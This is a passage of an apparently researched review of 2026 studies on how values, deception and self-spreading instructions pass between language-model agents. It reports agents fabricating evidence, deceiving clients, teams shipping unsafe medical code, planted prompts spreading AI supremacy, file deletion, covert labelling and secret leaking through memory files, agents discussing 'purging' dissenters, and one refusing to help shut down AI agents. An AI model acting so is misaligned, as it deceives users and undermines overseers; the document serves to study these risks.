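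For most of the models, a group's convention was also easier to overturn when agents had limited contacts than when any agent could meet any other. Llama was an exception, since its favoured conventions were hardest to overturn on the sparsest network. Fixed contacts sometimes helped groups agree. With one pair of words, large Llama groups never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each agent kept the same four contacts.

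The earlier formula for conformity suggested that the share that matters may be local, and these simulations support that. They also show developers a form of protection that takes little effort. If a few coordinating agents talk to all the others, keeping the intended values in those few matters more than keeping them in an average agent. Passaro and colleagues note that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, also has a strongly hierarchical structure.

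### Teams that do worse without any value spreading

A group of agents can behave worse than its members would alone, even if no member's opinions change. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model and worked towards the same goals.

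In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

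Teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But the gap was not always wider for more capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

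Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help because others are present. A coder assigned one module may never run the whole program. If it does and sees that the program sends sick patients home, it may treat this as somebody else's problem. Developers often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but here that left nobody in charge of the result.

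To test this explanation, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in each run tested the complete program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. After the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points, so the behaviours explained 84% of it. Most of the reduction came from attempts to fix the harm. The evidence is weaker for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

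Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this brought teams on all five models back to about the level of a single agent. The document seems to have worked by making agents more cautious, since it hardly changed how often they tested the program or found problems.

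None of this required a value to pass between agents, so bad behaviour in a group is not enough to show that a bad value has spread. Researchers could test for this by giving one member of the team the whole task to do alone. If divided responsibility had been the problem, the agent should go back to the safer choice, whereas an agent that had taken up a new value would still act on it. An agent influenced by a majority would also go back to the safer choice when alone, so researchers would also need to vary its teammates' reported opinions while keeping its responsibilities the same. If the agent's choices follow those opinions, conformity is the better explanation.

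### Does conformity protect an aligned majority?

At launch, nearly all the agents hold the values that developers intended, and training usually makes the model lean the same way. The rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted can show how much protection this gives. Suppose that opinion A is the intended value and that there are z committed opponents for every ordinary agent. The balance of opinion that ordinary agents see is then (m − z)/(1 + z), and they settle where

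m = tanh[β((m − z)/(1 + z) + h)]

If z is large enough, the solution in which most ordinary agents support A disappears and the group tips. The same calculation with committed supporters of A shows how many it takes to bring a tipped group back:

| Pull of the majority (β) | Leaning towards the intended value (h) | Opponents per 100 ordinary agents needed to tip the group | Supporters per 100 ordinary agents needed to bring it back |
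|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 40 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 56 | 15 |

These figures are for large groups, since a small group may tip by chance with fewer committed agents. With a leaning of 0.2, tipping the group takes twice as many opponents, and recovery takes about a fifth as many committed agents. A stronger pull towards the majority makes the group harder to move in either direction, so it protects an aligned majority but also makes it harder to restore one that has been lost.

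Several experiments suggest that the protection is weaker than a single value of β implies. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. Unanimously wrong peers pushed models away from right answers much more strongly than unanimously right peers pushed them away from wrong ones. Models also seem to follow each other more closely than people do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found this in group discussions, where following a worse majority just once could cancel the benefit of having a group. Conformity also depends on the direction of the push. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that models follow peers far more readily towards calling content unsafe than towards calling it safe.

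In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave wrong answers to match a group. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model tested conformed to answers close to its own, but hardly at all to distant ones. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. An agent would therefore probably reject plainly extreme values even if all its teammates held them. Gradual change is more worrying, because the study suggests that a series of small, plausible steps, each with a few supporters, could take a model further than one large majority could.

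Conformity also depends on who makes up the majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conformed more to a wrong answer when it came from members of their own group than when it came from outsiders. Outsiders would then find it harder to change an aligned group's values, but a rival value that began inside the group, for example in an agent that picked it up from a document, would not face the same resistance.

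The intended values most at risk are therefore the ones that models only weakly prefer. Most models have a firm view on helping someone build a weapon, but they may care much less about whether to report a teammate's shortcut or keep a log that nobody reads. Developers can measure this before they release a model, because the method used by De Marzo and colleagues needs only one agent at a time and invented lists of peer opinions. A developer could estimate β and h for each value it cares about and see which ones a group could lose.

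## Experiments where the most successful agents are copied

Agents with success bias copy whoever scored or earned the most, even if few others agree. Users do the same when they switch to the assistant that worked for a colleague, and so do developers when they build the next version from the current best one. Whether this is safer than following a majority depends on what the score measures, because good results often, but not always, come from good methods. Suppose a company ranks its sales agents by revenue and copies the top agent's prompt. This will probably spread good salesmanship if customers can easily return what they bought, but it may spread lying if they can't. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026) models groups of forecasters who imitate members with higher payoffs, and its key question is therefore how to design those payoffs.

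### Generosity in the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran the founding experiment of this kind in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents running on the same model each start with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, they meet in pairs as donor and recipient, switching roles from round to round. The donor gives any amount it likes, and the recipient receives twice that amount. Everyone finishes with 10 units if nobody gives, but if everyone always gives everything, the group's total doubles in every round after the first and the average agent finishes with 30,720. In any single round, though, the donor is better off giving nothing, and the pairings prevent recipients from reciprocating directly.

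Giving can still pay through reputation. Before deciding, a donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. Helping those who have helped others is called indirect reciprocity. Suppose giving costs the donor c and brings the recipient b, and donors know a recipient's record with probability q. A rule of giving only to agents with a good record can then resist free riders if

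qb > c

Here b is twice c, so donors need to know the recipient's record more than half the time. After the first round, they always know at least the recipient's latest donation. But while there are no free riders, agents that give to everyone do just as well as agents that follow the rule, and if agents that give to everyone become common, free riders can return.

After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' one-sentence strategies and scores, then modify those strategies to make their own. The process runs for ten generations. Agents that receive in the last round tend to finish richer, so Vallinder and Hughes ran each generation's game twice to give every agent that advantage once.

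The three models tested, all old now, behaved very differently. Average wealth rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little overall for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell in all five runs for GPT-4o. Runs of the same model also differed, with Claude agents becoming cooperative in three of five. In those three, the average first-generation donation was between 50 and 54% of the donor's resources, compared with 44 and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that groups end up mutually selfish if their initial generosity is below a threshold, much like the takeoff share under conformity, but five runs are too few to establish one.

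The strategies became more complex as agents passed them on. One Claude agent in the first generation opened by giving 40%. One in the tenth opened with 62%, weighed the last three donations in the chain differently, and gave less to stingy partners. It also planned to give more in the final 14% of rounds, but it couldn't apply this rule because nobody told the agents how long the game would last.

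Selection may not have been the main cause of the change. More generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, but in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run. However, new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, which was less true of new GPT-4o agents. These changes fall under the copying term of the Price equation, not selection, and Vallinder and Hughes did not rule out that they drove the trend.

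In another version, donors could punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude populations became richer with this option, while Gemini populations became much poorer because their agents punished in 14% of encounters. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters, a handful of cases across all five runs, so punishment itself can hardly explain their gain. The threat of punishment may have encouraged generosity, but Claude's runs varied so much that chance could also account for some of the difference.

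Information about third parties had a clearer effect. When donors saw only one step back instead of three, cooperation among Claude agents increased less, and Gemini's occasional gains disappeared.

### Users who copy better-paid assistants

In the donor game, every agent in a population ran on the same model. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each choose between Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user asks the chosen model for either a collective or a selfish attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". The model then writes a strategy for a game, first in plain language and then as a program, and the programs play against each other in groups of 4 or 64.

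After each set of games, every user compares notes with one other user, chosen at random. User i copies user j's model and attitude with probability

P(copy) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(π_j − π_i)))

where π_i and π_j are the two users' payoffs, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of selection, which Willis and colleagues set at 1. With equal payoffs, user i copies half the time. If j earned 0.1 more, i copies j 52.5% of the time, while j would copy i 47.5% of the time. The difference of 5 points plays the same role as B in the formula for content bias, and in general

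B = tanh(s(π_j − π_i)/2)

Unlike an ordinary content bias, this B changes as the population changes, because an agent's earnings depend on whom it plays with.

The agents played three games. In the public goods game, each contribution of one unit is doubled and split equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half a unit of it in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit worth two units, but only if at least half the group contributes. In the shared resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and if everyone harvests greedily in the first round, nothing is left. The table gives averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

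| Game | Group size | Most common choices | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini selfish (27%), Claude selfish (24%) | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT selfish (65%) | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT selfish (38%), Claude selfish (31%) | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT selfish (80%) | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | Gemini collective (43%), Gemini selfish (41%) | 56% | 91% |
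| Shared resource | 64 | Claude selfish (38%), GPT selfish (29%) | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance in how users are grouped. If half of all users choose a collective attitude, about one in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of such users. These groups do very well, and other users copy their members. A group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of collective users, so a selfish user can nearly always find contributors to exploit, until few are left.

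The assistant that spreads is not always the one that would serve everyone best. When each model's selfish strategies played public goods games among themselves, Gemini's kept welfare fairly high, while GPT's brought it close to the minimum. But in mixed groups of 64, GPT's selfish strategies took over, because an agent that contributes nothing earns more than the contributors around it. This did not require any assistant to disobey its user, because the users changed what they asked for.

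The simulated users had no brand loyalty and could switch freely, and their assistants couldn't communicate with or recognise one another. Willis and colleagues present the results as showing the direction of selection, not as a forecast. Stronger selection generally reduced the number of collective users further, and large groups remained riskier at every selection strength they tried.

Researchers would miss this pressure if they only watched how a given model responds to incentives. According to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), raising the stakes in a game strengthens selection when players imitate better-paid peers, so agents that never cooperate spread more easily. Yet five language models, taken together, used this never-cooperate strategy less often as the stakes rose.

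### Changing the game so that cooperation pays

If selection rewards selfishness because of how a game is scored, changing the scoring should change what spreads. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In its version, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

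The models averaged 7% across the four games, on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). Tewolde and colleagues then applied replicator dynamics, a standard calculation in which a model's share of the population grows if it earns more than average. The score fell to 2%, and GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often, disappeared from the population.

They then added arrangements that reward cooperation. The average score rose to 59% when the same players met repeatedly, to 70% when players could let a mediator act for them under published rules, and to 80% when they could sign contracts to pay each other for cooperating. Selection, which had lowered scores before, now raised all three to 99% or more. The models were told throughout to maximise their own points, so the increase didn't depend on kindness.

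In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition can make cooperation score higher than defection. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, which gives five rounds on average. If the other player cooperates until someone defects against it and then defects for good, an agent that always cooperates expects 10 points, or 2 per round. An agent that always defects expects 7 points, with 3 from the first round and 1 from each of the four others.

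The outcome also depends on when people compare scores. After one round, the defector leads by 3 points to 2. After two rounds, the agents are level at 4, and the cooperator leads from the third round on. A company would therefore copy the defector if it replaced its agents after every interaction, but the cooperator if it waited at least three rounds. The commenter who expected frequent judging of memories to favour short-term values made much the same point.

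Reputation helped less. When players changed partners every round and saw each partner's record, cooperation reached 32%, or 23% if the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. The models cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the selection calculation for reputation because their method needs fixed match-ups. The weak effect of reputation here contrasts with Claude's success in the donor game, although the models and games were different. Reputation may work better as models change, since *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that most model families were moving towards ways of judging donors that support more cooperation.

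Even the arrangements that worked do not guarantee cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each makes mutual cooperation a stable outcome for self-interested players, but universal defection is also stable, so the population still has to start with enough agents that cooperate under the new rules.

### A market that pays for short answers

The agents in these games knew the rules, so a change in their behaviour could reflect reasoning as well as selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which differed only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Nobody told them how the market worked or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

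Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, it paid 500 units for each wrong answer. In the token condition, it paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote and nothing for wrong answers. An agent with an average starting prompt lost just over 200 units a round in either condition, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. To break even, it had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy condition or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token condition.

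When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a modified copy of one of the five most profitable survivors, picked at random. Claude made the copy by rewriting the survivor's prompt, with instructions to vary it but no hint about what would improve it. In a neutral condition, the software removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

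| | Accuracy condition | Token condition | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founders with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Agents in each market came to do what that market rewarded. The token market took no account of accuracy, and accuracy collapsed there because models get fewer sums right when they don't write out their working. By the end, prompts in the accuracy market told agents to double-check their calculations, while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

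The neutral condition addresses the uncertainty left by the donor game. Accuracy and token use both rose in this condition, though neither rise was statistically significant with ten runs. This suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. That tendency may explain much of the extra writing in the accuracy condition, but selection had to overcome it in the token condition, which strengthens the evidence for selection.

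Selection for short answers was also severe. In 8 of the 10 token runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Strong selection for one trait can therefore spread or eliminate an unrelated value by chance. Suppose one of the 20 founders has an extra line in its prompt about protecting whales, which affects neither its accuracy nor the length of its answers. The line has about a one in 20 chance of being in the winning lineage, so selection doesn't favor it on average. But if it is in that lineage and survives the rewriting, nearly every agent will end up with it. Researchers could test this by adding such a line to one founder's prompt and counting the final agents that still have it.

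The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and its customers never stopped paying for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market that prices both accuracy and tokens as a next step. Their averages give a rough idea of the fines and checking needed to protect accuracy in such a market. Agents at the end of the accuracy condition wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those at the end of the token condition, and were right 84 percentage points more often. If each token costs 1 unit and each mistake brings a fine of 500, a careful answer costs 283 units more but saves 420 in fines on average. If customers check only some answers, they must check about two thirds for the careful agents to come out ahead. Legal advice and long research reports are much harder to check at that rate than arithmetic.

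### When persuading others is the reward

Many agents succeed by convincing someone, such as a customer choosing between bids. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities, costs and timelines, but the client saw only what the bidders told it. After a session, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions.

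All six models won more often after this revision, and a larger share of their statements contained deception. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. Deceptive strategies also worked better than honest ones in new scenarios. For example, the strategies Qwen developed when guided to deceive won every contract in nine unfamiliar scenarios, while those it developed when guided to be honest won 67%.

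Ying and colleagues' experiment shows that agents readily turn to deception when it wins contracts and the client can't check. It doesn't establish their conclusion that deception is evolutionarily stable, because each agent revised its instructions once, on its own, and there was no population in which honest and deceptive strategies could displace each other. The comparison with honesty is also weak. Under guidance to be honest, Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after revision without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sign that honest agents have to argue harder, but those claims were deceptive by their own definition.

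*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applied much more pressure through reinforcement learning. It used records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger model, the juror. The prosecutor worked from a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence easier to spot. Its reward was the change in the juror's estimated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

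Training made the prosecutor far more persuasive. Against a juror whose estimate started at 10%, the two main models raised it by 49 and 37 points before training, and both raised it by 86 points afterwards. They also fabricated more than four times as many claims per game. Against this juror, the number rose from about one to more than six. The models used over 25% more distinct misaligned strategies per game, counted from a list of 11 that includes misrepresentation, threats and impersonating an authority. Fabrication also increased when the models sold houses or gave nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

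Wei and colleagues compared strategies across 8,800 games. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger change in that belief. So were some legitimate strategies, including logical argument. The reward did not target lying or distinguish legitimate strategies from the others, so training could reinforce whichever effective strategies the model found most easily.

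Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked models whether invented claims were true, later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions did, especially when they answered in the role of prosecutor. It would therefore seem natural to teach a model to recognise its own fabrications, but this was one of the least effective remedies they tried:

| Remedy | Change in misaligned strategies (smaller model, larger model) | Limitation |
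|---|---|---|
| Describing good and bad strategies in the prompt | −6%, −14% before training | The benefit faded during training |
| Descriptions and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −45%, −16% before training | Part of the benefit faded |
| Descriptions and a penalty in the reward | −57%, −55% after training | Persuasiveness improved much less |
| Descriptions, clean examples and a penalty | −72%, −61% after training | Persuasiveness still improved less than without the penalty |
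| Training to detect fabrications | Almost no difference from training without it | Detection became nearly perfect, but behaviour hardly changed |

The penalty worked because it changed what counted as success, taking 0.3 off the reward for each misaligned strategy that another model found in the transcript. The largest possible gain against the juror who started at 10% was 0.9, so three such strategies would cancel even a perfect result. Without a penalty, the prosecutor sometimes noted in its reasoning which strategies the instructions prohibited and then used them anyway. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, and it can only discourage strategies that the auditing model recognises.

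### Debate strategies that carry over to new questions

Competition to persuade can also have good effects. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolved prompts for debates about short stories. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. The 35 starting prompts came from seven families, including logic, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the better half of each family survived and a model wrote new variants of them. (One family of deliberately bad strategies, kept as a control, lost its better half instead.)

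Reedi and colleagues changed only the definition of success. The persuasion score rewarded a strategy for winning debates, whether its answer was right or wrong. The truth score rewarded two strategies as a team if the judge chose the right answer. They then compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used during evolution and on new ones. Strategies evolved for truth often did better on the old questions but lost more accuracy on the new ones. For strategies evolved for persuasion, the drop was up to 13.9 percentage points smaller, and accuracy on new questions was often as good or better. The advantage was clearest when evolution used only a few questions. With 100 questions and a medium-sized model, the truth score did slightly better.

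This is consistent with the Old Bailey results, because Reedi and colleagues measured whether the judge reached the right answer, not whether the debaters were honest. Their debaters also faced an opponent who had read the same story and could expose a false claim, whereas the prosecutor faced no defence lawyer. When two debaters are equally skilled, the one with the right answer can draw on more evidence from the story, so better debating on both sides can help the judge. In one example run, logical strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues therefore warn against optimising for persuasion alone.

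### When honest agents earn more

A simple comparison captures much of the difference between these experiments. Suppose a lie raises an agent's expected score by g, someone detects it with probability d, and detection costs the agent L. Lying then pays if

g > dL

In the contract bidding, the client couldn't check claims, so the chance of detection, d, was close to zero and even a small advantage from lying was enough for it to spread. The penalty for misaligned strategies set the loss when caught, L, at 0.3, but if the auditing model missed half the lies, the expected loss would be only 0.15. In a debate, an informed opponent raises d without a separate auditor. Cooperation similarly depends on enough of the benefit returning to the agent that provides it, which is more likely in small groups, in long relationships and when contracts are enforceable.

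Copying the most successful agents also affects values that promote their own spread. A developer who copied the agents that finished the most work would have dropped the whale enthusiasts in the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, however persuasive they were. But if an agent's score depends on how far it changes other agents' minds, success bias favours the skills that a self-propagating value needs. The Old Bailey experiment suggests that it will favour dishonest persuasion unless the score also counts how the agent persuades.

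## Experiments with ideas built to spread themselves

Text can spread between language models even if nobody designed it to. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (2024), Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues repeatedly fed a model's reply back to it as the next prompt until it began to repeat itself. They used three small open models, all of them now old. The smallest, a version of Qwen, took a median of 13 steps to start repeating, TinyDolphin took 21, and Mistral 7B, by far the largest, took about 191. TinyDolphin and Qwen ended up making polite offers of help. Mistral often kept the meaning but changed a word or two, such as calling ethical collaboration "essential" in one step and "vital" in the next.

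They also let several models rewrite a shared pool of texts. With two models, the texts became identical except for about two characters, because TinyDolphin always added a space at the start and Qwen always added a line break at the end. When they added a third model and texts in several languages, the pool soon became entirely English because TinyDolphin answered everything in English. One pool began with the Declaration of Human Rights and ended more than 900 messages later with the models discussing an error in a web page's styling code.

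Much like the attractors in transmission chains, these texts lasted because the models' habits kept leading back to them. Unlike a self-propagating value, they gave no model a reason to look for new readers. Researchers have had to engineer self-propagating values to study them closely.

### A planted cause in a coding team

The most detailed study, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, used two settings. The first was the six-agent coding team, in which one agent had a system prompt instructing it to promote a cause by direct message. Each agent had 30 turns. The agent with the cause could message all five teammates in one layout, but only one in the other, which could reach the rest.

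The researchers tested four causes: the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, world dominance by one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over humans. To find effective prompts, they had a language model write variants, scored each one by how far teammates took up the cause, and had the model revise the best. Because these prompts were selected for spreading a cause, an agent that cared about whales without such a prompt would probably convert fewer teammates.

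At the end of a session, the software warned each ordinary agent that its context was about to disappear and gave it one last turn to write in its memory file. Another model scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. An agent that merely passed on a story about a whale scored 1. To score 3, an agent had to take up the cause independently, for example by building a tool for whale research. The researchers had also tried scoring whole transcripts, but agents sometimes played along in messages without adopting the cause. Questioning the agents afterwards didn't work either, because some models reacted badly to the sudden change of format.

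The memory file is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on agents using it. DeepSeek V3.2 seemed not to adopt AI welfare, mainly because it didn't write to its memory. The test also stopped at the end of the session, so it shows what agents saved but not how they would have acted the next day.

The benign causes spread more readily than the harmful ones, and they spread on every model tested except where DeepSeek's memory problem interfered. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not at all among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The researchers developed the harmful variants on Gemini, so Sonnet and GPT-5.4 were tested on texts tuned to a different model. The result for Haiku is stronger because the researchers first tried to develop harmful variants on Haiku itself and failed every time.

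Adoption was much lower when the cause had to pass through a single teammate. The search had selected for prompts whose first host could persuade five agents directly, and the agents it persuaded were often bad at persuading others. A value with one very persuasive advocate can therefore look contagious in a small team and still have low fitness.

Agents that adopted AI supremacy mostly wrote manifestos and scripts. An agent went as far as sending a command to the cloud service that hosted it in only one of 20 Gemini trials. Agents much more often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined the cause, and some of these discussions were between two agents that had both started out without it. If agents acted on such plans, they would silence dissenters whose messages might have persuaded others to resist.

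### From one host to the next

The second setting tested whether agents converted to an idea would convert others. Each agent had its own isolated computer, an empty memory file and, by default, the standard SOUL.md from OpenClaw. Two agents could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped their contexts and kept only their files. The new agent counted as a host if its files contained the idea and would probably lead it to pass the idea on when it next started up.

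Simulating every meeting would soon have become impossible, because a successful idea multiplies at each hop. The researchers therefore fixed the number of meetings per hop and divided them evenly among the newest hosts. If two of ten meetings produced a new host, each of those two hosts met five new agents in the next hop. The share of meetings that succeed is an estimate of p, the chance that a host passes on the idea when it meets another agent.

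Besides the ideologies, the researchers tested ideas that centred on an action. An agent would create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly label the files it saved to a project, delete a user's files or run an installation script from an unknown source. The chance of passing on these ideas depended heavily on where the host had stored them:

| Where the host kept the idea | Share of hosts | Passed it on | Failed because of the host | Failed because of the other agent |
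|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

SOUL.md is always in the system prompt, but hosts had to open any other file and take its contents seriously, and they often did neither. Excluding meetings that failed because of the host, the success rates were closer, at 71% for SOUL.md and 55% for other files. Most of the difference therefore came from hosts that never properly tried to pass on the idea.

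If p is the chance that an agent adopts the idea when it meets a host, the number of hosts grows when each host meets, on average, more than 1/p agents that don't yet hold the idea. This is the epidemic condition R₀ > 1. An idea in SOUL.md needs more than 1/0.55, or about 1.8, such meetings per host, while an idea in another file needs more than 1/0.17, or about 5.9. If 88% of new hosts store the idea in SOUL.md, regardless of which host converted them, the average chance of adoption is 50% and about two meetings per host are enough.

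This calculation assumes that each meeting has the same chance of success, however many other hosts an agent has already met. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found a different pattern for factual claims. They told small models that some number of their ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and measured how likely the models were to accept it too. The probability rose with the number of peers along an S-shaped curve. For a plausible forecast, the probability passed one half at three peers if the source was an expert, but at more than nine if the source was unreliable.

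With a curve like this, one host might convert nobody, no matter how many agents it met separately, while several hosts could convert a contact they shared. In simulated groups of 30 agents, a borderline claim reached an average of 67% of agents when agents' contacts tended to know one another, and 43% when contacts were random. The engineered ideas could pass from a single host, so they did not need reinforcement from several. Ideas that arise by accident may be less persuasive and depend more on such reinforcement.

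All four action ideas spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. Haiku passed on harmful actions even though it had rejected the harmful ideologies. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the actions as Haiku, although it had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding team. A developer who tests a model only with extreme opinions could therefore greatly overestimate its resistance.

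Even the susceptible models showed some resistance. A fifth idea, meant to make agents leak secrets, had some success on Gemini but failed completely on Haiku after several attempts. Some agents inspected the installation script before running it, so fewer took that action exactly as specified. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers placed an idea in its SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was empty.

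### When the ideology fades and the copying continues

The most important result about which values spread comes from ten-hop chains with the ideologies. The researchers counted an agent as a host if its files would lead it to pass something on, even if the original ideology was gone. They measured the ideology separately by asking the hosts questions. In one question, a user asked for tips on shutting down some outdated AI agents. One agent that had adopted the AI welfare cause said it was the wrong mind to ask, because its files recorded a promise to treat other minds as valuable.

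In some chains, the ideology scores fell from hop to hop while the idea kept spreading just as well. One version of AI supremacy became a routine for keeping the computer in good order until humans decided what to do next. A version of AI welfare lost its position on rights and kept only the custom of treating the next agent as real. Similarly, the message about American civilisation became one about Linux.

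The researchers identify two causes. Agents often merged the new ideology with the default SOUL.md, which contains an instruction to be helpful. They also restated the ideology in their own words, which tended to make it more acceptable to them. The same kind of change occurred in the retelling experiments, though the agents there were not trying to recruit others.

An instruction to pass something on can therefore have a higher fitness than the ideology that came with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each host meets three agents and converts half of them, but a fifth of the converts keep only the instruction. Each host of the full idea then produces 1.5 new hosts on average, of which 1.2 hold the ideology. Starting from one host, the tenth hop produces about 58 new hosts, but only about six of them hold the ideology. If more than a third of converts lost the ideology at each hop,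 it would die out while the instruction kept spreading. Someone who counted only the agents passing on messages would see growth in both cases.

Exact copying can keep an ideology from being lost as it passes from agent to agent. The researchers ran a new search in the chain setting that rewarded variants for keeping their ideology over two hops. Some of the winning variants included instructions to copy at least part of the text word for word, and these variants could keep the ideology mostly intact over ten hops. Gemini agents often agreed to overwrite their whole SOUL.md with the text. Haiku agents were more reluctant and stored exact copies in separate files. Many other variants that did well over two hops still lost their ideology over ten, so short tests don't reliably predict whether a value will last.

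When the researchers moved the coding team's prompts to the chain without this second search, the prompts for AI supremacy and German dominance failed to convert even the first agent, and the whale prompts lasted only a few hops. The prompts for the other three causes survived for ten hops, but their ideology scores were low and slowly fell.

Exact copying also has a disadvantage, because an idea that every host copies perfectly cannot adapt when it meets a more resistant model. Similarly, the near-perfect copier in *Self-Replicating Language Models* left nothing for selection to improve.

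### Altered copies over twenty hops

Agents sometimes changed even the texts they were supposed to copy exactly. To track these changes, the researchers ran each of the four action ideas through 20 hops of 20 meetings each. They wiped everything except SOUL.md between hops, so each idea could survive only in that file. They then measured how much of each later version's wording also appeared in the original.

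All four ideas lasted for 20 hops. Altered versions of the ideas about deleting and labelling files soon died out, and most surviving copies were identical to the original. The installation idea survived mainly as a shortened version. The advertising idea split into two groups, one that no longer resembled the original and one that gradually moved away from it. Some later versions included a note telling future agents they could change or abandon the idea.

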